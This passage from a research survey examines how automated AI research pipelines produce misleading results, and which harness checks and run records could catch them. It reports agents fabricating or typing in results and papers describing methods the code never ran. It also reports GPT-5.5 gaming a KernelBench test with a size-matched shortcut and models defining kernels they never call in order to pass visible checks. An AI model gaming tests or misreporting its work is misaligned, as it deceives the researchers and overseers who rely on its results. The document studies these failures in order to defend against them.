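| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

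Among the claims FabScore could check, 37% of those in accepted conference papers were fabricated, compared with 64% in rejected papers. However, FabScore could not check more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers.

One faulty line of code can also make many claims wrong at once, because every number in a column of a results table may come from the same script. One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, described as the share of trials that reached the goal, but the script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Simulated or typed-in values like this account for 44.6% of the 1,174 claims in which the experiment did not match its description, the largest group. Wrong formulas account for another 24.0%.

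The true rate of mismatches is probably higher than 21.2%. The main results came from a version of FabScore based on Claude. Human experts checked 144 claims that this version had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of them, so false alarms are rare. They did not look for mismatches it had missed. Chen and colleagues also tried a version based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the same 30 papers. It raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 flags, which suggests that the Claude-based version missed many real mismatches.

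Reading the papers would have revealed few of these problems. AI reviewers at the conference questioned only 13.8% of the claims that FabScore marked as fabricated.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) examines in detail one submission that used a language model to search for new catalysts. The paper reported more than 250 candidate materials generated with GPT-4, but without an OpenAI API key the program returns three hard-coded candidates. The paper also reports quantum-mechanical calculations of each material's energy, but the code draws random numbers instead.

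The three candidates are a clear example of a silent fallback, but they cannot explain the paper's results, which include more than 250 candidates. The paper's figures use data files that the submitted code could not have produced. The audit cannot determine whether the numbers came from unsubmitted code or were fabricated.

Claude Code performed this audit, and at least one of its arguments is weak. The main file imports NumPy only when run directly, which Claude Code took as a sign that the code never ran. But a direct run would still load NumPy, and the calculation would fail only when another program imported the file.

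### Correct scores for the wrong method

A score can be reproducible even if the paper describes a different method from the one that produced it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares five research systems on the same five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. All five research systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote three papers per problem. Of the 75 papers, 60 came from four existing systems and 15 from the team's own system, also called ScientistOne.

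The team reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one in the paper. They left out one problem because its score depends on the hardware. Separately, a panel of model judges compared each method's description with the code.

| System | Score reproduced | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
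| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The gap between reproducible scores and accurate method descriptions was clearest in DeepScientist. Nearly all of its scores were reproducible, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not contain.

One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a scheduling score of 3,311, but its code averaged 3,214 on reruns. The paper attributed the score to a method called STAR, with a compact way of detecting conflicts and a fast estimate of cost. The code instead used ordinary Python sets and ran the full simulator at every step. Meng and colleagues trace such errors to the pipeline's design, in which the stages that write the paper receive no information about how the solver works. They mention undisclosed fallback paths among the mismatches but give no count.

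The ranking of the systems is less reliable than the general finding. Meng and colleagues built the winning system and had to adapt the others to problems they were not designed for. AI Scientist-v2 needed such extensive changes that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its method descriptions with those of the other systems. People checked only a sample of the judges' decisions about methods.

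In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem using human judges. They examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI models, and excluded 92 because the data, code, model weights or report were missing. Claude models suggested possible problems in the remaining 96 projects, and three of the researchers checked them. In 28 projects, the code was inconsistent with the report. The most common fault, in 10 projects, was a method that ran but differed substantially from its description. Only one project's code defined a component that it bypassed or never called.

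The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 of the 96 projects, but 8 of those 33 had inconsistent code, so reproducing a number is limited evidence that the described method produced it.

Shen and colleagues also distinguish a mismatch from a test they could not finish. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues got 30.66 when they reran it. The file that should have held the model's weights contained a web page, so they could run only the last part of the experiment. They therefore recorded the result as blocked instead of wrong.

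### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these results would not describe any real population of research runs. The table gives the broadest problem rate from each audit.

| Audit | What it counted | Share with a problem | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Execution* | 30 reproductions | 57% | Automated checks, including a model's review |
| Yang and colleagues | 231 runs on tasks with traps | 34% | The researchers |
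| Chen and colleagues | 144 finished papers | 48% | Claude Code |
| Meng and colleagues | 75 finished papers | 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Shen and colleagues | 96 projects with usable files | 29% | The researchers, with suggestions from Claude |

Most of the 57% are incomplete experiments, which the Gemini-judged audit would not count as a problem if the paper described the code accurately. The 34% includes runs that disclosed their made-up data. The 29% leaves out nearly half the projects, and those with missing files may well have had more problems than the rest. The two versions of FabScore show that the choice of judge also matters a great deal.

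The systems also used different models. AI Scientist's papers came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MLR-Agent's came from o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest research models named in these audits are from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none is among the leading models of late 2026.

Rates may well have fallen since then. FabScore found fabricated claims in only 3 of 30 papers from FARS, the most recent system in its sample. But FARS's developers did not disclose which models it used, and its design differs from that of the older systems, so the improvement may not come from the models. A better model also would not necessarily fix AutoResearchClaw's mismatches if the stages that write the paper still cannot access the code.

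### Fallbacks caused by an import or validation failure

None of these audits separately counts fallbacks that began with a failed import or validation check. The closest figure comes from Meng and colleagues, who found that 5 of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solvers imported helper files that were missing when the team reran them. The imports failed, and the evaluator returned a fallback score that differed from the one in the paper.

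That looks like the failure in question, but it happened during the audit, and the helper files were presumably present in the original runs. The figure shows how easily a failed import can produce a misleading number, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in research.

The audit caused another fallback in two AI Scientist-v2 papers. Their solvers searched for good settings only if an environment variable was unset. The audit's software set that variable, so the solvers skipped the search and used their default settings. In one case the score fell from 26.26 to 22.34.

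One AutoResearchClaw paper did report such a failure openly. It gave a main result of 0.0 and attributed it to a "critical integration failure" with the evaluator. The audit counted this as an error because the paper's number did not match the code's, but a reader would at least know that the experiment had failed.

In FabScore, an unavailable model or dataset explained 3.8% of the claims with a mismatched experiment, or about 45 of all 6,978 claims. This rough figure probably underestimates fallbacks after a failure. A language model assigned one reason to each claim, and missing packages have no category of their own, so an agent that typed in a result because a package would not import would probably be counted under typed-in values.

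Shepard and Albrecht's bug-fixing study measured fallbacks more directly, because its harness recorded each one. But those fallbacks happened when an agent produced no patch within its step limit, not when an import failed. The audits of finished papers and projects mostly lack a record of fallbacks, so the auditors often cannot tell whether one ran.

Researchers could measure the rate directly by removing one required package from the container, giving a pipeline the same task many times, and counting how many reports name the method that actually ran, but none of these studies did this.

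## Which checks show that the intended code actually ran?

Auditors of finished papers often cannot tell whether a fallback ran, but a harness can test for one while it still has the program, the container and the data. Some tests take seconds, and others need another run. The failed loss function from earlier shows what each test can catch. The file margin_loss.py imports a missing package, load_loss catches the error, and the program trains with cross-entropy but prints "margin_loss: 80.2%".

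### Importing the file and running a few samples

The simplest check is to import margin_loss.py in a new Python process inside the experiment's container, without going through load_loss. If a module is missing, no handler catches the error, so Python stops with a ModuleNotFoundError and a nonzero exit code. The process should be new because Python keeps loaded modules in memory, and a copy left over from an earlier test could hide the problem. The check should also run on every machine that the experiment uses, since some may have an older container. A successful import shows only that the code can load, and the program may still never call it.

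The next step is a short run of the whole program. ABE-Ralph, the system in *Beyond Execution* that reproduces published papers, runs its code on 5 to 10 samples to check the data paths, memory use and GPU. This quickly catches a call with the wrong number of arguments, or a removed setting that stops training. It would not catch the failed loss, because cross-entropy also trains on ten samples without an error.

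AutoResearchClaw's instructions for writing code require a more demanding pilot run, with two conditions and three to five random seeds. If every condition gets the same score, the program prints a warning and adjusts the difficulty of the task before the full run. In the loss example, both conditions would use cross-entropy, but their scores would match and trigger the warning only if they used the same seeds and training was repeatable. Even then, changing the task's difficulty would not install the missing package, so both conditions would still use cross-entropy in the full run.

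### Counting calls and comparing configurations

A counter can show that the program called the inserted function. In *Dr. Kernel*, a model writes kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for programming graphics processors. A counter records each kernel launch to enforce the rule against programs that run no custom kernel. The evaluator tests programs in both training and evaluation mode, because one generated program skipped the real computation in the mode used for timing. Without this check, the model's progress levelled off after about 50 training steps.

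If the variable "loss_fn" points to cross-entropy instead of the new loss function, a counter inside the new function would read 0 after 1,000 training steps, when it should read at least 1,000. The counter has to be inside that function, because one attached to "loss_fn" would record 1,000 calls to cross-entropy and appear to confirm that the new loss had run.

A call count does not show how much the function contributed. In one program, the generated kernel did only a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. It took 0.014% of the total GPU time, compared with 86.15% for the kernels in a better program. *Dr. Kernel* therefore also rewards generated kernels for taking up a larger share of GPU time. This makes sense for kernels, which are supposed to take over the computation, but a loss function takes little time even when it works properly.

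The harness can also compare the requested configuration with the effective one. In the loss example, a few lines before training would be enough:

```python
effective = f"{loss_fn.__module__}.{loss_fn.__name__}"
if effective != f"{requested}.loss":
    raise RuntimeError(f"requested {requested}, got {effective}")
```

The program would now stop and report that it got "torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy". The comparison takes almost no computing time, but someone has to write one for every setting that matters. Comparing names can also miss an error. In the PEGASUS reproduction, which trained from scratch after a failed download, the model's name could have been correct even though its weights were not. The comparison also misses the error if an agent can edit the request to match what it ran.

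### Breaking the component on purpose

A perturbation test disables a component, or makes it return something useless, and runs the program again. If the result doesn't change, the component contributed nothing to it.

*DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) applies this test to a model that translates PyTorch programs into Triton kernels. The model sometimes just copies the PyTorch program, which gives the correct outputs. The verifier replaces each kernel with one that does nothing. If the outputs are still correct, something other than the kernels must have computed them. The test also catches a kernel that runs but whose output the program ignores, which a counter would miss.

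The harness could test whether training uses the new loss by multiplying the loss function's return value by zero. If training does use it, the model has nothing to learn from and accuracy should stay near chance. In the failed run, accuracy would still reach about 80% because training never used the function. A short training run is usually enough to show the difference, so this test can take much less compute than repeating the experiment.

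The change has to leave the rest of the file alone. If the harness replaced margin_loss.py with a new file that returned zero, it would also remove the faulty import. The new file would load, accuracy would collapse, and the test would pass even though the original run had used cross-entropy. The changed code should also return a useless value rather than raise an exception, because a broad handler might catch the exception and start another fallback.

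These tests are easier if the program has a switch for each component. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) requires generated code to include a way to disable or replace each main component while keeping the rest. According to the paper, this only makes the tests possible, and attributing a result to a component still requires running the comparisons.

A program can pass a perturbation test even if the component being tested does very little. For long programs, Guo and colleagues translate fragments of up to five operations, keep PyTorch for the rest, and choose the fastest combination. Such a program would pass if its output depended on just one small translated kernel. This mix is intended, but it would be wrong for a paper to describe the whole program as translated.

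### Looking for identical results

All of these checks can pass if the fallback is inside the component. Suppose a repair loop shows the model the import error. The model wraps the import in margin_loss.py in its own try statement and makes the loss function return cross-entropy when the package is missing. The file now imports without error, the program calls the function at every step, the name matches the request, and deliberately breaking the function ruins the training, but the experiment still compares cross-entropy with itself.

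When an experiment compares two loss functions, the harness can detect a silent fallback from one to the other by giving both the same small batch of predictions and checking that they return different numbers. This check takes less than a second and, unlike a comparison of final accuracies, doesn't depend on the random seeds. It would miss a fallback to a third loss function, because the outputs would still differ.

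Before running anything, AutoResearchClaw checks for identical code and hard-coded results. These checks could catch a copied function or a line that sets the accuracy to 0.85. They would miss the problem in the failed-loss program, because the two loss functions have different code and the accuracy is a real measurement. A made-up result is also harder to recognise if the code adds random noise to it, as one of the conference submissions did.

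Identical outputs in a research pipeline are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that anything failed. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model writes a faster version of a PyTorch program. They ran each original program with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input, and found three problems where the answer is always zero. One of these programs takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the average of what remains. Only that number remains, so the result is zero. A generated program that skips the calculation and returns zeros is correct on every input and can appear 30 to 200 times faster. The team removed these problems from the benchmark.

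### Eight strategies with the same result

Identical results can pass through a pipeline that has checks for them, as they did in AutoResearchClaw's fully automatic run on eight cross-validation strategies. The run reported zero bias and zero variance for every strategy, which would mean that the accuracy estimates were never off and never varied. That would be hard to believe for even one strategy, because estimates from small samples, such as those in this topic, nearly always vary.

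The pipeline could have caught the problem at several points. During planning, the model instances that debate the hypotheses accepted them without checking whether the strategies would give distinguishable results within the time limit. After the experiment, the run continued despite the checker's warning.

The registry stores values separately for each condition, but it held a real zero for every strategy, so the check on numbers passed. That check can establish that a run produced a number, but not that the number is evidence about the research question. The paper got a quality score of 4.0 out of 10, below the acceptance score of 5, but only after the pipeline had written and revised it.

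In a second run with scripted human guidance, the system was told to check that the strategies produced different results, that leave-one-out cross-validation fitted the time limit, and that the paper reported only what was in the logs. (Leave-one-out is slow because it trains a separate model for every data point.) This run found differences among nine strategies and scored 8.0. Liu and colleagues plausibly credit the guidance about the experiment, but they compare only one run of each kind, and the second also had guidance at several other stages. They also don't identify what caused the zeros, which could have been an ordinary bug or a fallback.

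A harness could automate the most useful of these requests by requiring the strategies to differ before the pipeline starts writing. The automatic run already had the necessary warning, so a rule for acting on it would have helped more than another check.

### ABE-Ralph's three tests

ABE-Ralph combines tests of the numbers, the logic and the code structure. The number test compares a reproduction with the published paper. Let m be the method's score in the reproduction and b the baseline's, and let m\* and b\* be the published scores. The test passes if both of these hold:

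sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*)

|m − m\*| ÷ |m\*| ≤ ε

To pass the test, a method must beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be within a set tolerance of the published one. The example contract in *Beyond Execution* sets this tolerance at 5%. A run can pass without using the intended method. Suppose a paper reports 83% accuracy for a new loss and 80% for cross-entropy. The run labelled as the new loss actually uses cross-entropy and scores 80.2%, while a baseline run with another seed scores 80.0%. The test passes because 80.2% is above the baseline score and only 3.4% below 83% in relative terms.

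The logic test is a function of the contract, the outcome and the logs:

logic = f(contract, outcome, logs), which is either 0 or 1

It is meant to detect shortcuts such as hard-coded values. The structure test compares the program's call graph, a map of which functions call which, with a reference graph for the method:

similarity(program's graph, reference graph) ≥ τ, and the code contains every required component

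Here τ is a minimum similarity. ABE-Ralph then multiplies the three results, each 0 or 1, so a program has to pass every test. The structure test could detect that an agent had deleted part of a neural network. It would probably not detect the failed loss, because the code contains both the new loss and the fallback, whichever one runs.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix describes much simpler tests than these formulas.

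| Test | Definition in the main text | Pseudocode in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The scores agree with the published ones in direction and size | The results file has entries for the datasets and the method |
| Logic | The contract, outcome and logs are consistent | Claude reads the claims and the report and decides whether the run met the claims |
| Code structure | The call graph resembles the reference and includes the required components | The main file contains each module that the contract names |

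In the pseudocode, the number test doesn't affect the verdict. Claude's decision becomes the verdict unless the results file or a named module is missing. The example contract names no modules, so the structure test would have nothing to search for. Claude also judges the report without seeing the code or the logs, so it has little reason to suspect a report that wrongly credits 80.2% to the new loss.

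The developers measured the value of each test by removing it. The full system scored 44.2 out of 100. The score fell by 0.7 points without the number test, 5.5 without the logic test and 1.6 without the structure test. They conclude that the logic test is the most important for containing shortcuts and that checking numbers is not enough.

The second conclusion is right for other reasons, as the loss example shows, but the ablation is weak evidence for the ranking. According to the appendix, the developers removed instructions from the agent's prompt instead of switching off the tests. To remove the structure test, for example, they told the agent to skip the search for existing code and deleted the guidance on writing code. The ablation therefore measures how these instructions affect the agent's work, not how many substitutions each test detects.

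The score doesn't count detected substitutions either. It is a weighted average of design (20%), reliability (25%), rigour (25%) and completeness (30%), so a run with an undetected fallback could score well. The paper doesn't state how many runs went into each average, and the results varied much more without the logic test. The drop of 5.5 points suggests that instructions to audit the work and look for root causes help the agent. The difference between 0.7 and 1.6 is too small to rank the other two tests.

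The full system also scores 44.2 in the ablation but 58.8 in the main comparison with other systems, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix gives the same formula for the ablation as the main text gives for the comparison, so the most likely explanation is that the two averages cover different tasks or different runs. The 14.6-point gap is more than twice the largest effect in the ablation. Claude Code, given the same contract information, scored 51.0 in the main comparison, which is between the two scores. The claim that ABE-Ralph works better than an ordinary coding agent therefore depends on which average is more representative.

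### Hidden tests

KernelBench normally checks a generated program on random inputs between 0 and 1. One problem asks for a faster version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions of the test data, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a genuine kernel for any other size. The program passed the test and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

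Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that also multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the shortcut, because ReLU should have turned all the negative numbers into zeros. Testing other input sizes would have missed it, since the program ran the genuine kernel for those. A launch counter would also have exposed it, because no custom kernel ran on the test data.

Hidden tests can also find errors in code that did run. One kernel calculated a variance with a formula that loses precision on large or very small numbers. It passed the standard test, but when the inputs were three times as large, its error reached 0.236, above the tolerance of 0.001. A call counter or a perturbation test would have missed this error. Hidden tests would still miss a PyTorch fallback that returns correct results.

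On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a program that passed the standard test and failed a hidden one. This count includes ordinary numerical errors, and a single model's failure is enough for a problem to be counted, so it is not a rate of cheating. GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times under the new evaluation, mostly because Zhang and colleagues also switched on a standard hardware setting that makes PyTorch itself faster.

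The hidden tests missed some shortcuts. Two language models reviewed the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch and agreed that six were suspicious. People examined those six and found that four used shortcuts.

### Checks that the model can see

A visible check usually tests for a sign of the intended method, and that sign may be easier to produce than the method. AutoTriton, another model for writing kernels, received no reward in training for code without "@triton.jit", the marker that labels a function as a Triton kernel. *Dr. Kernel* tested the released model on KernelBench's simplest problems and found that about 10% of its programs still used shortcuts, such as defining a kernel with the marker and never calling it.

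The same could happen with the checks on the loss function. If the requirement to call the new loss at every step is visible to the model, the model can add the call and ignore the result. If two conditions must not have identical scores, it can add a little random noise. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, since the model may only be making the smallest change that clears an error message.

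AutoResearchClaw's pilot run is especially vulnerable because the model is instructed to write this check as part of the experiment, so a mistake in the generated code could disable both the check and the component. Running the comparison from the harness's own code would be safer.

The standard prompt shows the model how the benchmark generates its inputs, including their exact size. To deal with the four remaining shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues removed this information and had the models write the programs again. None of the four still worked. A research pipeline can rarely hide this much, because the model needs to know the data and the method to write the experiment. But it can hide the particular inputs it uses for checking, such as a few predictions for which someone has worked out the correct loss by hand.

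Hidden tests can also become less useful as models learn what they check. Zhang and colleagues' four kinds of input are now public, so a model could learn to handle just those. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model told which hidden test it failed could adjust its program to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault. This is a problem for a repair loop, which needs detailed errors to work. A harness could return the full error when an import fails but report only a pass or fail for the hidden tests. It could also withhold some inputs until the repairs are finished.

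## What should a run record so that a fallback can be found later?

Most checks on the failed loss function need the program and its container. Someone who doubts the 80.2% score a month later may have only what the pipeline saved with it. A short record of each run is enough to reveal the fallback if it has the right fields.

### A record of the failed-loss run

The record below is in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. The hashes, version numbers and package name are made up.

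```json
{
  "run": "loss-comparison-07",
  "requested": {"loss": "margin_loss.loss",
                "model": "resnet18", "data": "photos-v2"},
  "effective": {"loss": "torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy",
                "model": "resnet18", "data": "photos-v2"},
  "code_hash": {"train.py": "9c41...e07b",
                "margin_loss.py": "51fa...3d90"},
  "container": "b7e2...114c",
  "packages": {"torch": "2.7.1", "numpy": "2.2.6", "marginlib": null},
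  "seed": 7,
  "validation": {"syntax": "pass",
                 "import margin_loss": "fail",
                 "ten-sample run": "pass",
                 "requested equals effective": "fail"},
  "fallbacks": [{"intended": "margin_loss.loss",
                 "used": "torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy",
                 "exception": "ModuleNotFoundError: marginlib"}],
  "exit_code": 0,
  "accuracy": 80.2,
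  "status": "degraded"
}
```

The requested and effective configurations differ only in the loss, and a program can find that difference without any code specific to loss functions. The value "null" means that the container has no package called marginlib.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The harness should compute the hash just before the run, because a repair loop may have rewritten the file several times. It should also read the package versions from the container, since a model's list of requirements usually leaves out the packages that other packages need.

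The fallback entry is the hardest to fill in, because load_loss catches the exception and prints nothing. The harness could provide a function for reporting fallbacks, but the generated code might not call it. Python can notify a monitoring function of every exception, including those that a handler catches. Libraries raise and catch many harmless exceptions, so the harness should record only those that reach the generated files. If the harness misses the exception, the two configurations still show the substitution, though not its cause.

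The fallbacks are in a list because one run can have several. AutoManifold, which falls back to t-SNE, can also turn an unreadable model answer into an empty data structure. One of its modes catches errors in every phase and continues, and its design loop may accept a minimal specification when it reaches the limit of three rounds. Susam and colleagues save two fields that distinguish a t-SNE map from a model-designed one, but a run in which two phases fell back needs an entry for each phase.

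The harness should work out the final status from the other fields. A run is complete if it passed every required check and used the requested configuration throughout. It is degraded if it produced a usable score with a substitute or with part of the experiment missing, and failed if it produced no usable score. If the harness cannot establish the effective configuration, it should not mark the run complete. The status should stay attached to the score, so that any table showing 80.2% can show "degraded" beside it.

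### A record for every attempt

Failed runs need records too. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a harness that keeps such records for a model that proposes changes to machine-learning programs. Before each trial, the harness saves a file that marks the trial as pending, and it deletes the file when the trial ends. If the process crashes, the file remains, and the harness must record a failed trial before it can start another. The harness adds one record per trial to a ledger and never edits or removes earlier records.

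Wong also ran a version that saved only successful trials, which left no record of the 43 out of 50 that failed. In one of the two tasks all 30 trials failed, so its ledger was empty, as if nobody had run the experiment. Wong chose the tasks to include a very high failure rate, so this is not an estimate of how much a typical pipeline loses.

The hashes helped in an experiment on how much of its own history the model should see. Wong had predicted an order among three settings, and only one of three repeats matched it. The hashes showed that in that repeat the harness had not restored the original program between settings, so each setting started from the program the previous one had finished with. Wong therefore discounted that repeat.

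Other trials in the same experiment show why recording a hash of the code is no substitute for recording the effective configuration. The model kept editing the batch size in the training file, but in the mode Wong used, the program read the batch size from an environment variable. Each edit changed the file's hash without affecting the result. Wong's ledger also has no status for degraded runs, only kept, discarded or failed, so a run that fell back to cross-entropy and returned a valid accuracy would be kept or discarded like any other.

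### Why a warning in a log is not enough

If the failed-loss program had printed "margin_loss unavailable, using cross-entropy", someone who read the whole log would have known what happened. But the pipeline copies only the last line into its results table, and the stage that writes the paper may never open the log. Searching for warnings is also unreliable, because their wording differs between generated programs.

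*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example log of a six-hour research workflow. It lists a few calls to models and tools, followed by "814 more runtime events, all faithfully recorded". Such a log records the order of the calls, but it doesn't connect a sentence in the resulting paper to the measurement behind it.

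Yin and colleagues propose giving each claim, experiment log and check result its own identifier, with explicit links between them. In their example, a draft claims a gain of 4.2 points but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The claim's record points to the relevant row of results, and a checker marks the claim as unsupported. A reviewer can then list all unsupported claims without reading the 814 events. They have not tested this proposal in an experiment, and it would miss the failed loss if the row contained only a name and a score, because the claimed 80.2% matches the measurement. The row also needs to record the configuration that actually ran.

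A log that the model writes can also leave out a fallback. Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code end each session with an entry listing the tasks it had finished, its technical decisions and the files it had changed. The entries helped the agent keep track of a long project, although the growing number of files became a problem. But the instructions did not ask for failed checks or substitutions. An agent could follow these instructions fully and still leave a misleading entry if it replaced a tree search and believed it had preserved the core of the project.

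### Why the harness should write the record

A harness can require evidence before it accepts a model's statement that a task succeeded. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this with MLflow, an experiment tracker that stores each run's settings, scores and files. Before a task starts, EviBound checks a contract that lists the files and measurements the task must produce. Afterwards, it checks that MLflow contains the run, with the status "FINISHED" and the required files. A contract can also set a permitted range for a measurement.

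Chen compared three versions of the system on eight small tasks.

| Version | Unsupported claims of success | Tasks verified |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask the model to criticise its own work | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Check after the run | 2 of 8 | 5 or 6 of 8 |
| Checks before and after the run | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The paper gives both 5 and 6 for the middle version. In the last version, the first check blocked the eighth task because its contract contained a placeholder.

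These results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Chen ran each task once per version, with one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run either exists in MLflow or doesn't. Looking up the same run twice will give the same answer, but a model may save its files in one attempt and not in the next. The first version was also not required to use MLflow, so missing evidence there doesn't prove that the work wasn't done. In the second version, the check after the run caught both unsupported claims, so the early check seems to have done more to avoid wasted runs than to prevent false reports.

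The failed-loss run would probably pass EviBound's checks. The run exists, it finished, its files are present, and its accuracy of 80.2% falls within any reasonable range. None of the checks verifies which loss function ran. EviBound also depends on the generated code to save its own evidence, and in one task the agent failed to save an output file. Similar code could easily save the name of the requested loss with a score from a different one.

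AutoResearchClaw separates the two jobs more cleanly, because its harness builds the registry of results and gives the model that writes the paper read-only access. The registry holds the mean, standard deviation and per-seed values for each experimental condition, and a check looks up each number in the draft under the matching condition. Outside the abstract, experiments and results sections, the check replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder instead of rejecting the draft.

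When Liu and colleagues removed this check, 5 of 10 papers reached the acceptance score instead of 3, but 3 of the 5 contained numbers that no run had measured, so the number of sound papers fell from 3 to 2. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often a model invents numbers. Liu and colleagues also kept the best-scoring of three attempts on each topic, which may favour drafts with invented results when nothing checks them. Still, three papers with invented numbers are enough to show that the check is needed.

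The registry accepts any real measurement, including the identical zeros from the cross-validation experiment, and it relies on the condition's name being right. A simple fix for the naming problem is for the harness to take the name from the effective configuration. It would then store 80.2% under cross-entropy, and a paper that reported this number for the new loss would fail AutoResearchClaw's existing check.

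### What a tracker does not compare

A tracker stores what the surrounding code sends it, so for the failed-loss run MLflow might hold the requested setting "margin_loss" next to the accuracy of 80.2. Ding and colleagues point out that a difference between a paper and the tracked configuration is found only when somebody compares them, and that trackers don't require this comparison. Work done outside the tracked code, such as a manual edit, leaves no entry.

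Comparing the records of two runs can be more informative than inspecting either one alone. *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026) describes EvoPilot, which checks that the two runs in an experiment share the same starting point, data and evaluator, and differ only in the approved change. Two runs can fail this check even if each is valid and well tracked. The failed-loss run and its cross-entropy baseline would also fail a comparison of their effective configurations, because the approved change is missing from the failed-loss run. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) likewise argues that a record of where a result came from does not establish what the experiment supports.

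The same comparison helps when a repeated experiment gives a different score. Ding and colleagues describe software from 2014 that compares the histories of two runs and finds where they diverge. If someone repeated the failed-loss run on a machine that had the missing package and got 83%, the two records would differ in the package list, the import check and the effective loss.

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the records are public. In Ding and colleagues' survey, 83% of systems released code and 71% released prompts, but only 38% released seeds or execution traces. Among the 22 systems from 2023 or later, 41% released seeds or traces, so the older systems do not explain the gap.

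This gap limits what a reviewer can find. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of methodological problem in automated research. The model's accuracy was close to chance when it had only the paper, and much higher when it also had the logs and code. The logs could show, for example, that a paper had reported a favourable selection of its results. The study recommends that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper from an automated system.

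### Faults in the harness's own record

A harness can write an incomplete record too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the record. A mistake in the harness can therefore go unnoticed.

They found such a mistake in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, though the saved records looked complete. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

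A digital seal can show that nobody changed a record after it was written, but not that the record is true. Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records and seal them with a chain of hashes, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before. The seal was valid in all 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't solve it either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked language models whether each record had been altered. One model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

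A second, independent record worked much better. A separate process logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started, and the files that changed. Dai and colleagues compared this log with the harness's record to find items missing from either. In their strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, although in 15 of them it found calls missing from SWE-agent's record.

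This second log would show an ordinary successful run even if the code had switched to cross-entropy, because the switch happens inside a single Python process that ends with exit code 0. If an import check runs in its own process and fails, its nonzero exit code would appear in the log even if the harness did not save the result. The log can therefore confirm what a check found, but only if someone included the check in the pipeline.

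### Audit agents

A pipeline that runs for weeks can produce more records than a person can read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) uses audit agents to read them. These are language models that answer questions about a research project from its saved history. DiscoveryAgent saves each research request with its report and, where relevant, a copy of the code at that point.

To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one project and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The best auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the saved history, but only 0.268 with just the final report. F1 combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

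Auditors did less well with the histories of two other research systems, even when those histories contained the evidence. In one case, a report had left out a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered over several experiments. Auditors could also miss a fallback warning if the harness saves it separately from the score.

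People also found more errors with an audit agent. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had inserted into a paper. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. The groups were very small. The first group also had the saved history, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of the records.

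These tests are easier than finding a silent fallback. The inserted errors contradicted something in the saved history, but a history without the effective configuration may contain nothing that contradicts the 80.2%. An audit agent did find one real problem, identifying the round in which an earlier version of a project had downloaded data reserved for the final test. Queen and colleagues restored the project to the end of round 5, blocked the download, and continued without repeating the earlier rounds.

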